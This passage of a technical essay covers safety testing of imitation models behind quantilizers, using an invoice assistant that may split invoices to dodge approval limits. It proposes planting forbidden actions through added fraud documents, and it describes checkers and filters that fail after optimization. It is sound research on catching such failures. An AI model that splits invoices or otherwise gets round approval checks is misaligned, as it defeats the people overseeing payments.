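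Gao and colleagues started their experiments with imitators trained on human demonstrations. But they measured KL divergence from the imitator and set its average score to zero, so their curves don't include a comparison with people. They varied the imitator only by size, using models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If the larger model imitated people better overall, that made little difference to average overoptimization. This is weak evidence about rare actions, because an action that reduces the score by 100 points and occurs once in 10,000 answers lowers the average by only 0.01.

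Aouad and colleagues' law can't answer the question either, because it assumes that the starting model's choices are independent of the gold scores. An imitator that overweights harmful high-scoring actions violates that assumption. The peak of a gold curve isn't a safe setting for q either. OpenAI's figure of about 10 nats describes where average quality began to fall, whereas the quantilizer's guarantee concerns the most harm that any cost function could assign.

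Testing after selection is still good advice for an imitator. Any error that raises an action's rank or probability makes the optimizer more likely to choose that action, even if the optimizer has no information about where the errors are. Errors are easier to measure in the reward model experiments, because a gold model can grade any answer, whereas nobody can look up H's probability of an action.

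The results also support testing at several strengths of optimization. In the worked curve, n = 12 and n = 3.5 million give the same gold gain, but further optimization increases the gain at n = 12 and reduces it at n = 3.5 million. The ranking of two systems can also change as optimization increases. In one comparison by Raychev and colleagues, the writer with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803, well above the writer with an untrained one. By the end of training it had fallen to 501, below the other writer's 542. For a quantilizer, the tester could use the planned q, a value ten times larger and one ten times smaller. If a harmful set becomes much more common at the smallest q, the developer has little room to increase optimization later.

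### A proposal for varying both errors

The following proposed experiment would add a gold reward model to the test in which a language model plays the clerks and imitators learn from its decisions.

The clerk model's instructions would make it take a recognizable forbidden action about once in 10,000 decisions. The researcher would train imitators on these decisions, adding varying numbers of documents that describe the action, such as fraud cases and auditing manuals, until some imitators give it about 10 times its true probability and others about 100 times. The clerk model itself would serve as the perfect imitator. A gold model would give the forbidden action a very low score, and the researcher would train several proxies on the gold model's labels, varying how many comparisons involve the action.

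If the two errors combine as the theory predicts, best-of-100 should take the forbidden action this often:

| Overweighting ratio | Proxy ranks it last | Proxy ranks it no higher or lower than other actions | Proxy ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost never | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 10 | almost never | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | almost never | 1% | 63% |

Real proxies would fall between these columns, and their rankings would vary by situation. The researcher should repeat the measurement for n from 1 to 10,000 and record the gold score each time. A million draws from each imitator would be enough, because OpenAI describes an estimator that reuses one pool of samples for every n by averaging over all possible subsets. The researcher should then do some reinforcement learning runs, since best-of-n results may not carry over to them.

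The most informative comparison would be between imitators with the same held-out loss. Overweighting the forbidden action by a factor of 100 raises the loss by about 0.0095 nats if the extra probability comes evenly from other actions. The researcher could build a second imitator whose loss rises by the same amount because it confuses two harmless, low-scoring actions. Held-out log-likelihood would be the same for both, but an optimizer-targeted test should predict that only the first is dangerous. If both turned out equally safe with realistic proxies, the extra work of the targeted test would be hard to justify.

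Planting the error would show its effects but not how often ordinary training produces it, so the researcher should also test some imitators trained without the added documents. Their overweighting ratios would be among the first direct measurements of how much an imitator overweights the actions an optimizer would choose, though these imitators would be imitating a model's decisions rather than people's.

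## Reading the result and deciding what to do next

An optimizer-targeted test produces M's probability for each high-scoring set of actions and a confidence limit on how often people take them. Suppose the search found that M splits one invoice in 1,000, and the pass mark is an overweighting ratio of 2. The conclusion then depends on the human sample:

| Human decisions | Split invoices among them | Ratio, with 95% confidence | Conclusion |
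|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | At least 10 | M fails |
| 3,000 | 0 | At least 1 | Undecided |
| 25,000 | 25 | At most 1.4 | M passes on this set |

The first result refutes the claim that M is faithful for this U, this q and invoices just above an approval limit. A good held-out log-likelihood doesn't offset this result, because the error barely changes that score. The tester hasn't shown that M fails in other situations, but the cause of the failure suggests where to look next. If M learned invoice splitting from fraud cases, it may also give too much probability to other tricks in those cases, such as backdating an invoice or inventing a supplier.

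An undecided result does not count as a pass, and the tester needs more human decisions unless the company already forbids the action and can compare M's probability with its limit directly.

### What an empty search supports

When a search finds no errors, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find an error if there was one. Suppose one imitator in five has a dangerous error, and a faithful imitator always passes. If the search catches half of the faulty imitators, one that passes still has an 11% chance of being faulty. If the search catches 95% of them, the chance is 1.2%.

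A tester can estimate this catch rate by planting errors. A colleague trains 20 copies of M, each with a different harmful habit of known probability, and the tester searches them without knowing the habits. If the search finds all 20, the tester can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 86% of such errors. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so the catch rate for natural errors could be lower.

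The choice of situations also limits the conclusion. Suppose the tester draws 300 situations at random, and the search in each has a 95% chance of finding any harmful set above the probability limit. If no search finds one, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 1.1% of situations contain such a set. At 300,000 draws per situation, this takes 90 million draws from M.

The report of an empty search should state all of these limits, for example:

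> We tested M with the utility function dated 1 March and q = 0.01, in 300 situations drawn at random from last year's invoices above the approval limit. In each, our search had a 95% chance of finding any high-scoring set of actions that M gives a probability of at least one in 100,000. We found no set that reviewers judged harmful. With 95% confidence, at most 1.1% of such situations contain one. We did not test rarer actions, smaller values of q or other utility functions.

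If the tester compared some sets with human behavior, the report should also give the limit on each ratio, the number of human decisions, and who made them. The test is far too limited to support the claim that "M is faithful to people."

### How a result can mislead

| Problem | Effect | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| The search is weaker than the deployed optimizer | M looks too safe | The deployed agent reaches higher values of U than the search did |
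| The tester counts a set in the same data that suggested it | M looks too dangerous | The ratio drops in fresh samples |
| The overweighted actions are harmless | M looks too dangerous | Reviewers who don't know the source of the actions see no harm in them |
| The human sample comes from a different population | Either | The human rate varies widely between companies or groups of clerks |
| The developer has trained M on the cases found, round after round | M looks too safe | A different search still finds actions of the same kind |

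A search can be weak because of bad luck in training. If a tester had trained only the agent that Cohen and colleagues discarded for its low reward, the tester might have recorded a pass. Testers should therefore run each adversarial search several times and compare the scores.

Harmless overweighting can also hide a harmful error. Suppose phoning the manager scores highest, and M does it in 2% of cases while people do it in 0.5%. A 0.01-quantilizer then always phones. If the developer corrects only this error, the quantilizer can split one invoice in ten, as in the earlier example where M phoned in 0.5% of cases. Although the harmless error is no reason to fail M, the developer has reason to test M again after correcting it.

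Repeated patching is harder to notice because each round looks like progress. Suppose M gives 20 equally likely tricks for avoiding approval a total probability of 0.1%. The search finds five, and the developer trains M until it never uses them. If M otherwise stays the same, the other 15 have a total probability of 0.075%, so a 0.01-quantilizer may use them in 7.5% of its decisions. The same search may well miss them again, so M could pass without being much safer.

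The tester can check for this by giving the developer only half of the cases found. If the probability M assigns falls a hundredfold for those cases but only twofold for the half held back, M has learned to avoid particular tricks but not the clerks' general reluctance to evade approval.

Two independent searches give a rough idea of how many tricks remain. If one team finds 12, another finds 10, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four are left. This assumes every trick is equally easy to find. Usually both teams find the easy ones, so the number left is probably higher.

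### When training removes the failures a test needs

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how trying to save work by testing only the optimizer's outputs can go wrong for a related component, a model that checks whether an output meets one of several requirements.

In one experiment, a language model proposed engine designs, which succeeded only if they were feasible and met a mass requirement. One checker scored feasibility, and Cieślak and Łubiński measured how often it scored a randomly chosen successful design above a randomly chosen failed one. Training the language model raised the share of feasible designs from 26% to 87%, but this rate fell from 0.80 to 0.51, about what guessing would achieve. When they tested directly whether the checker could tell feasible designs from infeasible ones, however, it scored between 0.94 and 0.99 in matched runs.

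The explanation is a change in the mix of failures. Let f be the share of failed designs that are feasible and fail only on mass. Then

measured quality = (1 − f) × quality on infeasible designs + f × quality on feasible designs that fail on mass.

The feasibility checker has little information about mass, so its quality in the second group is close to 0.5. In one set of runs, f was 0.97, and the checker's quality was 0.966 in the first group and 0.519 in the second. The formula gives 0.03 × 0.966 + 0.97 × 0.519 = 0.532, which matches the measured value. Even a perfect feasibility checker's quality fell from 0.833 to 0.515 as the mix changed. With f at 0.97, a measured quality of 0.53 is compatible with any quality on infeasible designs, from 0 to 1.

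Retraining the checker on recent outputs in response to the low score can make the checker worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on programs for processing heart recordings, which had to stay within limits on delay, computation and memory. The original checker recognized violations perfectly, scoring 1.0. After retraining on the optimized model's outputs, labelled by overall success, a neural network checker scored 0.88 to 0.91 and one built from a set of decision trees scored 0.52 to 0.57. Labelling the outputs by whether they broke the limits didn't always prevent the drop, because the optimized model broke them too rarely for the checker to learn much. Adding an equal number of outputs from the original model kept the score at 1.0.

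The type of added example also mattered in a test on text. A checker for annoyance in online comments scored 0.545 when its training data contained only eight annoyed comments. Adding 80 random comments raised the score to 0.550, while adding 80 annoyed ones raised it to 0.606. Cieślak and Łubiński chose this test after seeing other results, and all their checkers were small, so the size of these effects may not carry over to large models, although the formula holds for any checker.

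The imitator's test can mislead if the classifier that counts split invoices misses them. After the developer retrains M, a count of zero in 1,000 of the quantilizer's outputs could mean either that the outputs contain no split invoices or that the classifier failed to recognize them. The tester should therefore keep the split invoices from the first search and use them to check the classifier before each new count.

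The tester should also keep a reference sample of human decisions and ordinary outputs from the original M. With only a targeted sample, the tester can't tell whether retraining damaged M's ordinary behavior or made the classifier flag normal payments.

### Raising q, collecting data or asking a person

The quickest response to a failed test is to raise q. The table shows the effect in the invoice example, where M splits one invoice in 1,000 and the company accepts one split invoice in 1,000 decisions. The last column assumes that U follows a bell curve under M.

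| q | Highest rate of split invoices | Average U, in standard deviations above M's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |

Raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 removes 90% of the risk and about a third of the benefit, which may be a good trade. But meeting the company's limit still requires q = 1, which removes all the benefit. If better training first reduced M's probability of splitting to one in 10,000, q = 0.1 would be enough to meet it. A larger q also admits lower-scoring actions that the first search didn't examine.

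To improve M itself, the developer can record what people do in the situations that the search found and train M on those records. Training M only on ordinary decisions would be slow. M needs a hundredfold reduction to meet the limit at q = 0.01, which would take 100 times as much training in Zucchet and colleagues' simplified model. The developer has to keep the new training records separate from those the tester will use for counting.

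Results in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) suggest that asking people how likely they would be to take M's actions, though cheaper, is a poor substitute for observing the actions they choose themselves. The paper studies a student model that learns from a teacher and aims for a small KL(student‖teacher), the direction that penalizes the student for doing things the teacher rarely does. It proves that the student can need far more data when it chooses the actions and learns only the teacher's probability for each than when the teacher chooses the actions and reveals its probability for them. In the worst case, the gap grows almost in proportion to the number of possible actions. This is because a low probability for the student's action shows only that the student should do something else, while the teacher's own actions show what it prefers.

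Clerks can't state their probabilities, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but its reasoning probably still applies. If M learns only that people don't split invoices, it may move the probability it gave to splitting invoices to another trick.

A company can also let the agent refuse an action or pass it to a person. Suppose a filter catches 99% of split invoices and sends them to a clerk. The faulty M with q = 0.01 then splits 0.1% of invoices, which just meets the limit. If the filter also stops 5% of harmless payments, clerks handle about 14% of all decisions. The filter works only for harms that somebody has already identified.

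An agent that asks whenever it is uncertain could cover unlisted harms too, but how often it would have to ask depends on how predictable people are. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions and tries to maximize its chance of never making an irreparable mistake. They prove that, in general, any such learner either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that is learnable in a standard sense, the rate of asking can fall towards zero over time while the learner's performance approaches the mentor's.

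*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives a method for deciding when to hand over. The agent follows one policy that fits the human demonstrations and compares it with a small set of other policies that also fit them. It stops as soon as any of the others would act differently. The method needs examples of the new situations, but not of what people did in them.

A few validators can be enough, by symmetry. If K validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution over policies, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the agent, so the chance that the challenger disagrees before every validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). Goel and colleagues extend this to every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the true human one. With 99 suitably chosen validators, the agent would continue past its first departure from human behavior in at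 most about 1% of the example situations, on average.

The efficient version works only if people always do the same thing in the same situation. Clerks vary, so the agent would have to add up small differences between distributions and stop when the total became too large. Goel and colleagues have no efficient algorithm for this case. They also prove that, even for a single decision, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the cube of the required accuracy, so cutting errors tenfold could take 1,000 times as many.

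### The lowest probability among plausible models

The responses so far reduce overweighting or limit its effects. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitator that would not overweight any action in the first place, provided its assumptions hold.

It starts with a list of models of how people might behave, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights as it sees human decisions. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models. For each action a,

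M(a) = the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives to a.

These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks a person to choose the action. In an invented example, three models remain after training, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the clerks in the data have never handled an invoice in a foreign currency:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Weighted average | Minimum |
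|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request approval | 70% | 60% | 80% | 68% | 60% |
| Hold the invoice | 29.9% | 40% | 20% | 31.94% | 20% |
| Split the invoice | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.06% | 0 |
| Ask a clerk | – | – | – | – | 20% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average, so a 0.01-quantilizer that starts from it could split 6% of these invoices. The pessimistic imitator never splits one itself, but it asks for help one time in five.

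If the true human distribution H is among the remaining models, the minimum can't exceed H(a) for any action a, so the overweighting ratio is at most 1 everywhere. Cohen and colleagues show in their later paper that an optimizer within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of H, which an ordinary imitator can't guarantee.

The developer must not rescale the minimums to add up to 1, because if they add up to 0.01, rescaling could make M overweight an action by a factor of 100. A quantilizer should take its top share q from the original total of 1, and ask a person when the minimums don't fill that share. With minimums that add up to 0.004 and q = 0.01, it would act in 40% of cases and ask in 60%. Asking adds a little risk, because the clerk may split the invoice. If the imitator acts without a quantilizer and asks with probability θ, the chance that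 somebody splits the invoice can be up to 1 + θ times the human rate. This factor compounds over many decisions.

The guarantee fails if H isn't among the remaining models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that H stays among them forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is H's prior weight. If w is one in a million, an α of one in 100 million makes that probability at least 99%. But a developer doesn't know w, and a list of models that a computer can handle may not include H.

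The other drawback is the number of questions. In a toy example, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients, with about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked a person about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. Only three steps in eight involved a client, so it asked in about 4% of real decisions.

The proven limit is far weaker. The sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is at most

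(number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³.

With ten actions and the values of w and α above, this is about 2 × 10³², so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask at every step throughout any realistic deployment. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't know whether better bounds are possible. They suggest starting with a long run of human decisions, which would usually raise the weight of the true model.

In the forum discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen's 2021 post about the result, Paul Christiano argued that some of these questions are unavoidable. In his example, there are N models of a person, one of them correct, and N risky decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, only one wrong model predicts something other than the correct action. The imitator can't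 tell these cases apart, so it has to ask every time, and the number of questions grows as one over the prior weight of the correct model.

Cohen replied that the example is unrealistic because ordinary data would soon eliminate most wrong models. Vanessa Kosoy then sketched a method in which the number of questions depends mainly on the ratio of the malicious models' total weight to the correct model's weight. Christiano thought this ratio might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and pointed out that running so many models for each decision would also require more computation. They disagreed about which wrong models a learner would really consider, and nobody in the discussion had data on that.

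There still seems to be no practical version of the pessimistic imitator for large language models. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues said that how to approximate it was an open question. They suggested that a group of separately trained models might be a step in the right direction. But where a catastrophe is possible, they were reluctant to rely on such a group without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations of the data.

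The closest method that a developer can run today comes from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It combines several models whose probabilities are available. In its strictest form, it picks a model at random, draws an output, and accepts it with probability

(lowest probability that any model gives the output)/(average probability over all the models).

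Otherwise it abstains. The chance of drawing an output is its average probability across the models, which cancels the denominator, so each output appears with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule, applied to a fixed group of models. It avoids overweighting an action as long as at least one model in the group doesn't overweight it. A second model could therefore correct M's error on split invoices if it never saw fraud cases, but probably not if it was trained on the same fraud cases as M.

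The main obstacle, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Suppose that at every token, two models each put 1% of their probability on tokens that the other rules out. Their overlap over 500 tokens would be at most 0.7%, so the strictest method would abstain more than 99% of the time. The models would overlap much more on short, structured decisions such as "approve", "hold" or "split".

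Kalai and colleagues tested a less strict form on images. Two sources were ordinary, and the third hid a credit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained 37% of the time when allowed one attempt and never abstained when allowed four, although each extra attempt loosens the safety bound. The two ordinary sources overlapped completely because they used the same image model. The method would probably abstain more often with separately trained models.

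*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers a guardrail that uses several plausible hypotheses to estimate a limit on the probability of harm before each action. Like the filter, it needs a definition of harm.

### Testing again

After a change, the tester doesn't have to repeat everything, because H doesn't depend on M, U or q.

| Change | Repeat | Keep |
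|---|---|---|
| New training for M | The search and M's probabilities | Human counts, unless the developer trained M on those records |
| Different U or q | The search, starting with the stored draws from M | M's probabilities and human counts for sets already measured |
| A new filter | The check of the filter on stored failures and ordinary payments | The search results for M |
| A different population of clerks, with the same prompts | Human counts | The search and M's probabilities |

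After M is retrained, the tester should first measure the probability it assigns to the cases the developer never saw, then repeat the original search to see whether anything has improved. The next search should use a different method and new situations, and preferably be run by people who don't know what the developer changed. Finally, the tester should compare the new M with the old one on the reference sample.

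Suppose the developer of the invoice assistant has trained M on new data and wants to return to q = 0.01. If 300,000 fresh draws from M contain no split invoices, the tester can be 95% confident that M's probability of splitting is at most one in 100,000, which meets the limit. But even if M now splits invoices as rarely as clerks do, once in a million times, there is only a 74% chance that 300,000 draws will contain no splits, so the tester should plan for a larger sample.

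Each retest also gives a faulty imitator another chance to pass by luck. If that chance is 5% each time, a developer who submits ten equally faulty versions has a 40% chance that at least one passes. The tester can prevent this by halving the allowed chance with each attempt, to 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on, which keeps the total within 5%. The 3 in the counting rule then becomes 3.7 for the first attempt and 4.4 for the second, which increases the sample size modestly.

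If searches still find new tricks at the same rate after several rounds, further patches are unlikely to make M faithful. The company can still use the assistant with q = 1 if M's own error rate is acceptable, or have a clerk approve every payment above the limit.
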